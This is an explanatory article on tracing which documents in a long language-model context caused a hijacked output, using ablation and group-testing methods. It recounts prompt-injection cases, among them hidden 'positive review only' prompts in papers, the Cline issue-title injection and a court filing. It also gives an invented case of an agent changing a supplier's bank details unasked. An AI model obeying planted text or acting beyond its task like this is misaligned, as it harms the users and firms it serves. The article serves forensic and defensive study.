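# Finding the document or example that hijacked a language model with a very long context

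## What went wrong, and what has to be found?

Context traceback is the search for the part of a language model's input that caused a particular output. A language model is a program that continues text. Its input, the *context*, holds everything the model can draw on for one answer apart from what it learned in training: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents the surrounding software adds. When the model misbehaves, for example by praising a bad paper or running a stranger's command, an investigator has to work out which of those texts was responsible. A person can usually read a context of a few paragraphs and guess, but guessing becomes unreliable when there are hundreds of documents, so the investigator has to run the model again with some documents left out and see what changes. Choosing which documents to leave out so that few runs are needed is a problem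 in *group testing*, the theory of finding a few faulty things in a large collection by testing them in batches.

### What a long context holds

Models read text in *tokens*, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

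People type very little of this context themselves. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and pastes them into the context. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives Bing Copilot, Google Search with AI Overviews and Perplexity as examples. An *agent*, a model that can act through software tools, also receives tool results, such as the contents of a file it opened or a web page it fetched. Developers often add *demonstrations*, worked examples of the task, which the model tends to imitate. Here, an *item* is any separable piece of the context, such as a document, passage, tool result or demonstration.

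People other than the user can reach each of these channels, and some use them for attacks. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) defines *prompt injection* as an attack in which a model obeys text as a command when that text should have served only as data. The attack works because the model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which nothing marks one part as the developer's instructions and another as a stranger's web page. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, describes *indirect* injection, in which an attacker plants the command in a document that somebody else later gives to a model without knowing the command is there.

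In *knowledge corruption*, the attacker plants a false statement, rather than a command, in a source that the software searches, and the model repeats it as fact. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. It usually comes from the user. A long context also leaves room for jailbreaks that work through the large number of demonstrations they contain.

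Hidden commands now appear in ordinary email and web traffic. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant. Three months earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another firm, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

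### Two incidents

The best-known case comes from academic publishing. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden prompts in research papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries. According to a passage of the report quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, the prompts appeared in 17 papers, mostly in computer science, and were one to three sentences long. Typical wording was "give a positive review only". White or tiny text hid the prompts from human readers, but a reviewer who pasted the paper into a language model would have pasted the prompt too. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* reports, citing the journal *Nature*, that it remains unclear how often AI reviewers follow such instructions.

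The second case caused definite damage. Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, had set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the *issues* (bug reports and requests) that people post on its page at GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and that the agent could run commands on its host machine. Through several more steps, an outsider could use this to reach the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. On 17 February 2026 an unknown party used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. That version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of some 4,000 downloads.

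The Cline case is useful here because people searched for the text that caused the break-in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traces it to one issue from late January, whose title contained instructions for the agent. Its poster had closed it within about five minutes and changed the title to "user error". The issue had disappeared from GitHub by the time of the investigation, but Bargury recovered the original title from an independent archive. Experimental evidence came from the security researcher Adnan Khan, who had reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. His *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes testing a title of this kind on a copy of the project, where the agent carried out the planted command in every attempt.

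Khan's trials show that such a title was enough to hijack the agent, but not that this title led to this theft. Writing before the unauthorised release, Khan called this route "the most obvious path" but left open whether the intruder had used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still uses the word "reportedly" for that link. The harm came almost three weeks after the text, a delay that is possible when agents act over many steps. The agent handled one issue per run, so each run contained very little text from outsiders, which made the investigators' search easier.

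### Contaminated, suspicious, or responsible

Discussions of these cases tend to conflate three questions. *Detection* means checking whether the context contains anything that should not be there. *Inspection* means judging which item looks malicious. *Causal search* means finding which item made the model produce the output. Only causal search deals with the *culprit*, which is the item or set of items whose presence produced the unwanted behaviour.

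*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a detection method may establish that a context contains a malicious instruction without being able to pinpoint the instruction's location or source. In the paper, a search can begin with a detector's alarm, but also when a developer finds a bad output in testing, a user reports one, or a fact-checking system flags one. In those other cases, the investigator may have only an unexplained output and no sign of an attack.

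Inspection is less reliable than it looks, because malicious text can have no effect. In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed documents with instructions in white three-point type, telling any AI system that read them to take his side. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the instructions had no model to act on there. In a Brazilian case, the court's AI did read hidden text asking for superficial scrutiny of a filing, but flagged it instead of complying. The lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

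Malicious text can also be inert because the model never received it, and this probably misleads investigators more often. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI assistants, each inserted by a different method. Two of them, in an HTML comment and in an image's alternative text, never reached a model because the software that extracts text from web pages drops both. The other four arrived as ordinary page text. Somebody who inspected the page's source after an incident would find all six instructions, including two that could not have caused it. The search therefore has to start from the context as the model received it, which may differ from the documents on the server.

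The opposite error is to overlook the text that caused the failure because it looks harmless. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, in answer to a question about cheese that would not stick. Wang and colleagues trace the answer to a joke comment on Reddit that the search had placed in the context. The comment was not written as an attack, so there would have been no reason for a filter for malicious instructions to block it.

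Howard (2026) produced a similar effect on purpose in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. Howard gave two current assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF of an algebra quiz with five printed questions and asked for worked answers. One version also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but available to software that extracts the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth problem, correctly. The hidden text was harmless, yet it changed what the assistants did. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers, many of them about agents that store and reuse what they have read, and similarly concluded in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that unsafe influence need not begin as harmful content.

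Inspection is still worthwhile because it is quick, a crude injection is often obvious on sight, and a likely candidate takes only a few runs to check. But a team that deletes the most suspicious-looking document and investigates no further may leave the real cause in place, in which case the behaviour will come back.

### Necessary, sufficient, and the three kinds of cause

A claim that an item caused an output needs a definition of "cause" that can be tested by rerunning the model. An *ablation* is a rerun with some of the items left out. Let *N* be the set of all items, and let *b*(*S*) be 1 if the behaviour appears when the model receives only the instruction and the items in *S*, and 0 if it does not. Suppose the behaviour appears with the full context, so *b*(*N*) = 1. Item *i* is *sufficient* if the behaviour appears when *i* is the only item included, so *b*({*i*}) = 1. It is *necessary*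 if removing *i* alone from the full context stops the behaviour, so *b*(*N* without *i*) = 0. Both definitions also apply to sets of items.

Text that is sufficient in isolation may not cause the behaviour when other documents are present. For example, an injected command that works alone may do nothing when another document warns against it. Treating *b* as either 0 or 1 is also a simplification, because models often give different outputs on identical inputs. In practice, *b* is a *behaviour rate*, the share of repeated runs in which the behaviour appears.

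If a single culprit works alone, it is usually both necessary and sufficient, so the two definitions pick out the same item. They give different results when there are several culprits.

In an *any-of cause*, each culprit is enough on its own to produce the output. Wang and colleagues imagine a model asked for the release date of the second season of the television series *Andor*. One item in its context is an injected command to output April 22, 2025, and another is an honest sentence stating that the season launches on that date. Because either item is enough, removing one changes little, and a person who removes items one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

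An *all-of cause* works only when every culprit is present. In an example from the same paper, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One item states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model can answer that Alice is taller when it has both items, but it has no basis for the answer with only one, so someone who tries the items one at a time will find nothing.

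A *threshold cause* consists of many similar items that produce the behaviour once enough of them are present. Suppose a shop gives its assistant a few hundred past replies as demonstrations, and in 60 of them the staff granted a refund without a receipt, against the written policy. The assistant might follow the policy with only ten such replies but start to copy the staff with 40, so it is not useful to blame any single reply.

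Any-of and all-of causes are special cases of a threshold cause. If there are *m* culprits and the behaviour needs at least *t* of them, then *t* = 1 gives an any-of cause and *t* = *m* gives an all-of cause. Stopping the behaviour requires removing at least *m* − *t* + 1 culprits, so that fewer than *t* remain.

| Kind of cause, with *m* culprits (*m* at least 2) | Is one culprit sufficient? | Is one culprit necessary? | Fewest culprits that produce the behaviour | Fewest removals that stop it |
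|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | Yes | No | 1 | *m* |
| All-of | No | Yes | *m* | 1 |
| Threshold, with *t* between 1 and *m* | No | No | *t* | *m* − *t* + 1 |

The shop has 60 bad replies and a threshold of 40, so the last column is 21. If only 20 bad replies were deleted, 40 would remain and the assistant would keep handing out refunds as before.

### The running incident

The following incident is invented to make the arithmetic concrete. All its figures are calculations, not measurements of a real system.

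A manufacturer uses an agent to manage its supplier accounts. A clerk asks the agent which invoices are overdue. The software fills the context with 1,024 items of 200 tokens each, or 204,800 tokens in total: emails, contract passages, results from the accounts database, and demonstrations of how staff handled earlier requests. Every run also includes a 2,000-token instruction containing the developer's rules and the clerk's request. This brings the full input to 206,800 tokens, about a fifth of a one-million-token window. The agent lists the overdue invoices, but it also changes the bank account number on file for one supplier, which nobody had asked it to do.

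Fortunately, the company's logs hold the entire context as the model received it. The unwanted action is also easy to recognise in a rerun, since the agent either tries to change the account number or doesn't.

Reading everything would take one person around ten hours, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, and might well turn up too many possible causes. The reader might find a scanned invoice with a command in white type, a genuine notice from the supplier about its new bank, an email that refers to a form containing the new account number, and a few dozen demonstrations in which staff update account details without asking anyone. The command in white type looks the most suspicious, but it may have done nothing. Any of these could be the cause, alone or in combination.

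If a single item caused the hijacking, there are 1,024 candidates. If it took a pair acting together, there are 523,776, and for a trio, 178,433,024. Testing the candidates one by one is tedious for single items and impractical for pairs or trios, so each run has to provide information about many items at once.

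## What is a single test, and what does it cost?

In one test, an investigator chooses a group of items, called a *pool*, and reruns the model in one of two ways. An *inclusion test* keeps only the pool and shows whether the behaviour appears. A *removal test* deletes the pool from the full context and shows whether the behaviour stops.

### Keeping a pool or deleting it

Both tests start from the logged context. To run an inclusion test on a pool *G*, the investigator copies the instruction, adds only the items of *G* in their original order, and runs the model. If the behaviour appears, *b*(*G*) = 1 and the pool contains enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the pool is not a complete cause, though it may still contain one of two items that produce the behaviour together.

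In a removal test, the investigator deletes the items in *G* and runs the model on the rest. If the behaviour stops, *G* contained something that the remaining items could not replace. If the behaviour continues, the remaining items are enough to cause it, but *G* may still contain a second culprit that would also have caused it.

Deleting one pool is the same as keeping all the other items, so a single run on half the context tests both whether the kept half is sufficient and whether the deleted half was necessary. The two tests differ in practice when the pool is small, because keeping only the pool produces a very short input and deleting it produces a very long one.

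Tests that score each item separately have their own names. *Single text contribution* keeps only one item at a time. Wang and colleagues score item *i* by *p*(*O* | *I*, *i*), the probability that the model produces the original output *O* when given only the instruction *I* and that item. *Leave-one-out* deletes one item at a time and scores it by the resulting fall in probability, *p*(*O* | *I*, *N*) − *p*(*O* | *I*, *N* without *i*), where *N* is the full set of items. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) subtract the logarithms of the two probabilities instead. Leave-one-out on *n* items takes *n* + 1 runs, one for each deletion and one for the full context.

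The earlier table of causes implies that single text contribution tends to miss all-of causes, leave-one-out tends to miss any-of causes, and both tend to miss threshold causes.

Two control runs should come before any search. The first repeats the full context to confirm that the behaviour comes back. The second contains the instruction but no items, because a model may produce an output from what it learned in training, as Wang and colleagues point out. For the incident, the two controls take 208,800 tokens. If the agent still changes the account number in the second run, the fault lies in the rules, the request or the model, and searching the documents would not find it.

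### Reading the outcome

The most direct way to read a test is to let the model write a new output and check it for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen answer appeared anywhere in the new output. This check takes little compute, but it would also count a reply that quoted the answer to reject it. An agent's actions are easier to judge. In the supplier incident, the software can check whether the agent tried to call the tool that edits account numbers, regardless of what else it writes.

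If the model's probabilities are available, the investigator can run a test without generating a new output. The software appends the original output to the shortened context and reads the probability the model gives each output token. This produces a graded score, so the test can detect an item that made the behaviour only somewhat more likely. For long outputs, logarithms are more practical than raw probabilities. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole output has a probability below one in a billion, and such small numbers are hard to compare. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) therefore average the log probability over the output's tokens.

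The score depends heavily on which tokens it covers. Most of the agent's output in the incident is a legitimate list of invoices, and deleting the invoice records would lower the probability of that list, which is irrelevant to the account number. Wang and colleagues suggest splitting a long output into separate statements and tracing each one. For an agent, the relevant part is the unwanted tool call. However, each token's probability depends on the earlier output. If the agent wrote "I will now update the bank details" before the call, that sentence makes the call likely whichever items the investigator deletes. The scored span should therefore start at the first sign of the unwanted action.

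Many commercial interfaces return only text. An investigator can then compare the new output with the original and use their similarity as the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures:

- the closeness of the two texts' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning;
- BERTScore, which compares such representations token by token;
- BARTScore, the probability that a separate model would produce the original text from the new one;
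- a model's estimate of whether one text implies the other.

They recommend using log probabilities when they are available, and found that BERTScore came closest to reproducing the explanations that log probabilities give. In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people judged the BERTScore explanations faithful than the log-probability ones, but the survey measured how convincing the explanations looked. The experiments covered summaries and question answering, with models of at most 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For closed models, Wang and colleagues used BLEU, an older score that counts shared word sequences.

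Similarity is a poor measure for the supplier incident because two replies with the same list of invoices would look almost identical even if the agent changed the account number in only one of them. Checking for the tool call needs no more access than computing a similarity score, and it detects whether the agent made the change.

### What else changes when items disappear

A test should ideally change only whether the chosen items are present, but it also changes the length of the context, which may itself affect the model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed irrelevant text between a problem's information and its question. When the inputs were extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but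 its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the content of the added text matters far more than its length, at least in lookup tasks. Small models had to recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the statement. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when statements of the same form replaced the neutral text. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code.

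Liu's result adds a reason why an item that can hijack the model on its own may have done nothing in the incident. In the full context, a command to use a new account number competes with database records that show the old one. An investigator who finds such an item should therefore also delete it from the full context.

Deleting items also moves the later ones towards the front, which can affect how well the model uses them. Some items depend on their neighbours. An email may refer to "the form above", and a tool result makes little sense without the call that requested it, so treating the call and its result as one item is safer.

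The most awkward disturbance comes before the first run, when software cuts the context into items and can split an instruction in two. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately by ending one passage with "When the query is [query], output" and starting the next with the wrong answer. Neither passage is sufficient alone, so the cut turns a single culprit into two passages that are both needed. *PromptLocate* (2025) allows for injections that cover several segments, and searches for the injected instruction and its accompanying data in separate steps.

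Cutting the context at natural boundaries helps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start from units such as retrieved documents or paragraphs and divide only the important ones into sentences, phrases or words. Larger units are less likely to split an instruction, but they leave more text to read. When Wang and colleagues compared 100-word passages, paragraphs and sentences, their method found 99% of the paragraphs with injected text, against 70% of the passages and 54% of the sentences. Part of that gap arises because the method reports five segments by default, and an injection touches more segments when they are short. Deleting the reported segments cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 4% or less at all three sizes.

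### Deleting, masking and filler

An investigator with access to the model's internals can hide an item without deleting it. Language models process each token by drawing on earlier tokens, with weights called *attention*. *Masking* sets the attention on an item's tokens to zero while every other token keeps its original position number. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) masks sources in place for one of its comparison methods, so the output being explained keeps the same token positions in every run. The mask has to hide the item from all later tokens, not just from the answer, because documents that come after the item can otherwise pass its content on.

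*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no agreed recipe for partial masking, which makes an item only faintly visible to the model. Complete masking is simpler. Liu checked on a Llama model that it is equivalent to deleting the tokens and leaving a gap in the position numbers. This is a problem when the gap is long, because models rarely encounter long gaps in training. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled the code in 48% to 54% of trials when the neutral text was masked, and in 96% to 99% when it was visible. Recall fell much less in a smaller model from the same family.

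Du and colleagues had also masked the irrelevant text, and they took the drop in accuracy as evidence that length itself lowers accuracy. Liu's comparison undermines that interpretation for lookup tasks but doesn't settle the question for reasoning, because Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens. Both studies used models much less capable than those of late 2026, so the size of either effect in a current agent is unknown.

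As a rule of thumb, deletion is safer than masking when the gap would be large. In the incident, masking one item leaves a gap of 200 tokens in a context of 206,800, which is probably harmless. Masking all but one would leave gaps totalling 204,600 tokens, whereas deleting those items would leave a short input, which models handle routinely.

The remaining option is to replace an item with harmless text of equal length, which preserves the positions and needs no special access. The choice of filler matters more than one might expect. In Liu's MMLU comparison at 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

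| What surrounds the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| The neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% |

Whitespace did the most damage of any filler, although it looks the most neutral. Its effect varies widely between models. Du and colleagues found that 30,000 whitespace tokens lowered MMLU scores by 67.6 percentage points for Claude 3.5 and 1.0 for GPT-4o.

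Artificial replacements can be worse. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that replacing an input with an average or zero value can introduce signals unlike anything in the model's training, and uses a dedicated mask token instead. In *OmniTrace* (2026), replacing every token of a passage with the same average embedding lowered the log-probability of the output by 1.70 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, whichever passage was replaced. This divides each token's probability by about 5.5, so a test with the average embedding would make every passage look important. Blank tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, which reduces each token's probability by about 3%.

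Ordinary text of the same kind is a better filler. For example, an email about parking could replace an email about bank details. To check the filler, the investigator can use it to replace a few items that clearly have nothing to do with the behaviour. The behaviour should continue. However, padding an inclusion test to the original length increases it from 2,200 tokens to 206,800, so padding makes sense for confirming a finding rather than for searching.

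### A cost model

Let *h* be the length of the instruction, *L* the length of an item and *k* the number of items kept, and suppose the model writes *r* tokens in reply. A run then costs

*a* + *p*(*h* + *kL*) + *qr*,

where *a* is the fixed charge for starting a run, *p* the price of an input token and *q* the price of an output token. The instruction acts as a second fixed charge, because every run repeats it. With *n* items in total, an inclusion test of *g* items has *k* = *g* and a removal test has *k* = *n* − *g*.

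In the incident, *h* = 2,000, *L* = 200 and *n* = 1,024. Keeping one item takes 2,200 input tokens and deleting one takes 206,600. Testing every item gives these totals:

| Procedure | Item text only | With the instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Single text contribution | 204,800 | 2,252,800 |
| Leave-one-out, without the control run | 209,510,400 | 211,558,400 |

Leave-one-out takes 94 times as many tokens as single text contribution. At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens, that is $423 against $4.50. The gap widens as the context grows, because doubling the number of items roughly doubles the tokens needed for single text contribution and quadruples those needed for leave-one-out. This is why Liu and colleagues and Liaw and colleagues look for ways to estimate leave-one-out scores from fewer runs or runs that use less compute.

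In single text contribution, where each run keeps one item, the repeated instruction makes up 91% of the tokens, so larger pools use fewer tokens per item. A run that keeps 32 items takes 8,400 tokens, fewer than four single-item runs combined.

For an investigator using their own hardware, the relevant measure is computation rather than listed prices. Liu and colleagues use the standard approximation that processing a token takes two arithmetic operations per model parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, leave-one-out on the incident would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations and single text contribution about 3 × 10¹⁷. The approximation leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes substantial at 200,000 tokens, so it understates the computation leave-one-out needs.

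Tang and colleagues ran 64 ablations per explanation with a model of about 7 billion parameters. This took 9.5 seconds on one set of conversations and 25.5 seconds on another with conversations about three times as long. Memory was a tighter limit than time, because the software stored a score for every word-piece in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and two bytes per score, the incident's full context would need about 53 gigabytes just for these scores. Computing scores only for the output tokens avoids most of this memory use.

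Output length affects cost mainly in short tests. Suppose the agent writes 300 tokens per run and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The output then adds 68% to the cost of a test that keeps only one item, but less than 1% to the cost of a test that deletes one. The 68% can rise much higher if the model writes out long reasoning before it acts. The software can avoid some of the output cost by stopping a run as soon as the agent attempts the unwanted action.

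If an agent makes three tool calls before the harmful one, a single test needs four passes through the model, each with a slightly longer context. The test must also send the calls to a copy of the system or answer them with recorded replies. Otherwise, each test that reproduces the harmful call would change the supplier's bank details again.

Waiting time depends on whether the runs can overlap. If a run takes 20 seconds, 1,024 runs in sequence take 5.7 hours, but with 50 running at once they take about seven minutes. Single text contribution and leave-one-out can both overlap their runs because the investigator can write down every test in advance. If the investigator instead chooses each test based on the last result, the tests must run in sequence, and 20 of them would also take nearly seven minutes.

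### What cached prefixes save

Much of this work is repetition. In most language models, the internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two inputs begin with the same text, software can store the results for that shared *prefix* and reuse them.

Single text contribution tests each document alone with the instruction, which is the prefix that all the runs share. If the whole instruction comes before the documents, the model processes its 2,000 tokens once and then 200 new tokens per document. The total is 206,800 tokens, the length of the original input, so testing every document alone would require no more new input than running the agent once. In practice, the clerk's request may come after the documents, and the model would then have to process that request again in every run.

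Caching helps less with leave-one-out. After the investigator deletes item *i*, the stored results for everything before it remain valid, but the model has to process everything after it again, because it computed the stored results for those items with the deleted item in the context. Over all 1,024 deletions, the model processes 104,755,200 tokens, plus 206,800 for the full run that fills the cache. That is about half the original total, in line with the theoretical saving that Liu and colleagues derive, though they measured a speedup of about 1.6 times rather than 2.

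The saving from caching depends heavily on where the deleted item sits. Deleting the first item leaves 204,600 tokens to process again, while deleting the thousandth leaves 4,800. If the suspects are spread through the context, starting with removal tests near the end therefore uses the least computation. On a commercial service, the saving also depends on pricing, since providers usually discount cached tokens rather than make them free.

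## How many tests are needed when every answer is reliable?

Testing each item from the incident on its own takes 1,024 runs. Caching reduces the computation those runs need, but not their number. Group testing reduces the number by putting many items into each run. This section assumes that reruns are reliable, meaning that on a given input the agent either always tries to change the account number or never does. The next section deals with real models, which are less consistent.

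### Dorfman's blood pools

In the 1940s the US army had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, using a blood test that came back negative for nearly all of them. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing the blood of several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. After a positive result, the laboratory tests each member separately. Bertolotti and Jadbabaie (2020), in *Network Group Testing*, give an example with one infected person among 50. Pools of ten require five tests in the first round and ten in the second, for a total of 15 instead of 50.

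The best pool size depends on how many culprits there are. With *n* items, *k* culprits and pools of *s* items, the first round takes *n*/*s* tests and the second at most *ks*. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at *s* = √(*n*/*k*). The total is then at most 2√(*nk*), as Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett show in their survey *Group Testing* (2026). With one culprit, the incident needs 32 pools of 32 items and at most 64 tests. With three, it needs pools of about 19 items and at most 111 tests.

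Putting related items in the same pool can reduce the number of tests. Bertolotti and Jadbabaie simulated outbreaks on the real social network of 310 students at a Danish university. Dorfman's scheme took 112 tests on average with random pools of ten, but 75 when each pool was drawn from the same community. Items in a language model's context can also be related, because an attacker who controls one website or email account may plant several items through it. If all three culprits came from one source and shared a pool of 19, finding them would take 73 tests instead of 111.

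### The counting bound

There is a limit to how far any scheme can reduce the number of tests. Each test has two possible outcomes, so *T* tests can produce at most 2^*T* different sequences of outcomes. If two possible sets of culprits led to the same sequence, the investigator could not tell them apart. Every possible set therefore needs a sequence of its own. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, this means

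*T* ≥ log₂ C(*n*, *k*).

Aldridge and colleagues call this the *counting bound*. It applies whether the investigator chooses each test after seeing the last result (an *adaptive* search) or fixes all the tests in advance (a *non-adaptive* one).

| Number of culprits among 1,024 items | Possible sets | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 2 | 523,776 | 19 |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 28 |

In practice the investigator does not know the number of culprits, but this makes little difference. A context of 1,024 items contains 178,957,824 sets of one, two or three items, so the minimum is still 28 tests. If the investigator also doesn't know whether the cause is any-of or all-of, the number of possibilities at most doubles, which adds at most one test. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 items adds only one test for a single culprit and three for a trio.

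Stopping early sharply reduces the chance of naming the right set, which is at most 2^*T* / C(*n*, *k*) after *T* tests. For three culprits, this bound is 75% after 27 tests but only 0.6% after 20.

### Repeated halving

For a single culprit, the simplest adaptive search reaches the bound exactly. The investigator keeps 512 of the items and runs the model. If the behaviour appears, the culprit is among those 512. If it doesn't, the culprit is among the other 512, which need no test of their own because the control run has already shown that the full context produces the behaviour. The next run keeps 256 of the remaining candidates, the one after that keeps 128, and so on until the tenth run keeps one of the last two and identifies the culprit.

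The same procedure, known as *binary splitting*, also works when there are several culprits and each is enough on its own to cause the behaviour. Each search finds one culprit. The investigator sets it aside, tests all the remaining items together, and searches again if the behaviour is still there. Finding three culprits this way takes at most 33 tests, ten for each search and one after each search to check whether any culprits remain. The investigator doesn't need to know the number of culprits beforehand.

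Those 33 tests are five more than the bound because the early ones provide little information. With three culprits, a pool of half the items contains at least one about seven times in eight, so the investigator can usually guess the result. A test is most informative when both results are equally likely, which for three culprits means a pool of roughly a fifth of the items.

Frank Hwang's *generalized binary splitting* starts with smaller pools for this reason. If there are at most *k* culprits among *n* items, the pool size is the largest power of two that does not exceed (*n* − *k* + 1)/*k*. This is 256 in the incident with *k* = 3. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the investigator discards all 256 items and works out a new pool size for the rest. If it does appear, the investigator finds a culprit in the pool with eight halvings and continues the search with *k* = 2. Finding up to three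 culprits takes at most 29 tests, one more than the bound. However, the investigator has to choose *k* in advance. If it is too low, the search may end with a culprit still in the context, so a last run on everything that remains is worthwhile.

Pooling loses its advantage when culprits are common. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that when at least 36.9% of the items are culprits, no scheme that must identify them with certainty can guarantee fewer tests than testing each item once.

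### Choosing every pool in advance

Ten tests are also enough to find one culprit when all ten run at the same time. Each item gets a number from 0 to 1,023, written as ten binary digits. The first pool contains every item whose first digit is 1, the second every item whose second digit is 1, and so on. The culprit's number has a 1 for each pool in which the behaviour appears and a 0 for each of the others.

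This design fails when there are two culprits. In binary, item 2 ends in 010 and item 5 in 101. If both are culprits, the last three pools all produce the behaviour, and the results point to item 7, which is innocent.

Finding several culprits with fixed pools requires more pools than finding one, along with a rule for interpreting the results, called a *decoder*. Aldridge and colleagues illustrate two decoders with an example of seven items and five pools. The last column below lists the items still under suspicion after the investigator clears every item in a negative pool.

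| Pool | Items kept | Does the behaviour appear? | Items still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 6 | No | none |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Yes | 2, 4, 7 |
| C | 1, 5 | No | none |
| D | 2, 3, 5, 6 | Yes | 2 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 6 | Yes | 4 |

The decoder *COMP* (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) clears every item that was in a negative pool and reports all the others. Pools A and C were negative, which clears items 1, 3, 5 and 6, so COMP reports 2, 4 and 7. *DD* (definite defectives) then looks for positive pools with only one uncleared item. Pool D has only item 2 left and pool E only item 4, so both must be culprits, and DD reports only those two. Item 7 may or may not be a culprit, because items 2 and 4 already account for the result of pool B. One more run, with item 7 alone, would settle it.

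With reliable answers, COMP reports every culprit but may also report innocent items, while DD never reports an innocent item but may miss culprits. Which mistake is worse depends on how the results are used. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (McMorrow and Scarlett, 2025) contrasts quarantine early in an outbreak, where confining a few healthy people is acceptable, with tracing illegal activity, where a false accusation is not. The manufacturer could use COMP's list to decide which documents to keep away from the agent for now, and DD's list to decide which supplier to accuse.

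Random pools work well with both decoders. Suppose there are three culprits and each item has a one-in-four chance of entering each pool, so that a pool contains about 256 items. A pool clears a given innocent item if it contains that item and none of the culprits, which has a probability of ¼ × (¾)³, or 10.5%. After *T* pools, about 1,021 × 0.895^*T* innocent items have not been cleared, on average. With 90 pools that number is 0.045, so COMP identifies exactly the three culprits at least 95% of the time.

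Guaranteeing the right answer takes many more pools. Applying the same calculation to every possible trio at once shows that some set of 233 pools would work for all of them. In general, Aldridge and colleagues explain, the number of fixed pools needed for a guaranteed answer grows roughly with the square of the number of culprits, until testing each item alone is just as good. If a small chance of error is acceptable, the number of pools grows only in proportion to the number of culprits times a logarithm.

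In theory, fixed pools can do better than COMP, whose 90 pools for the incident are more than three times the counting bound of 28. McMorrow and Scarlett summarise results showing that, for very large collections, the best fixed designs match the bound as long as the number of culprits stays below about *n*^0.409. For the incident that would be 17 culprits, but the result describes a limit as *n* grows.

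### When parallel tests beat a sequential search

At 20 seconds per run, ten fixed pools tested in parallel take 20 seconds, and ten halvings done one after another take over three minutes. Few investigators would care about that difference. But an agent that works through dozens of tool calls before it misbehaves may need ten minutes per run, so the pools would take ten minutes and the halvings an hour and 40 minutes. Fixed pools save no time if the service allows only one run at a time.

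A few rounds of parallel tests are often better than running tests one at a time or all at once. To find one culprit, the investigator can split the remaining candidates into four parts each round and test three of them in parallel, since the fourth must contain the culprit if the others don't. This takes 15 runs in five rounds, so half the waiting time of halving. To find three culprits, a first round of 45 random pools leaves the culprits and about seven innocent items as candidates, and a second round can test these ten individually. The two rounds take about 55 runs with no chance of error, compared with 90 runs and a small chance of error for a single round.

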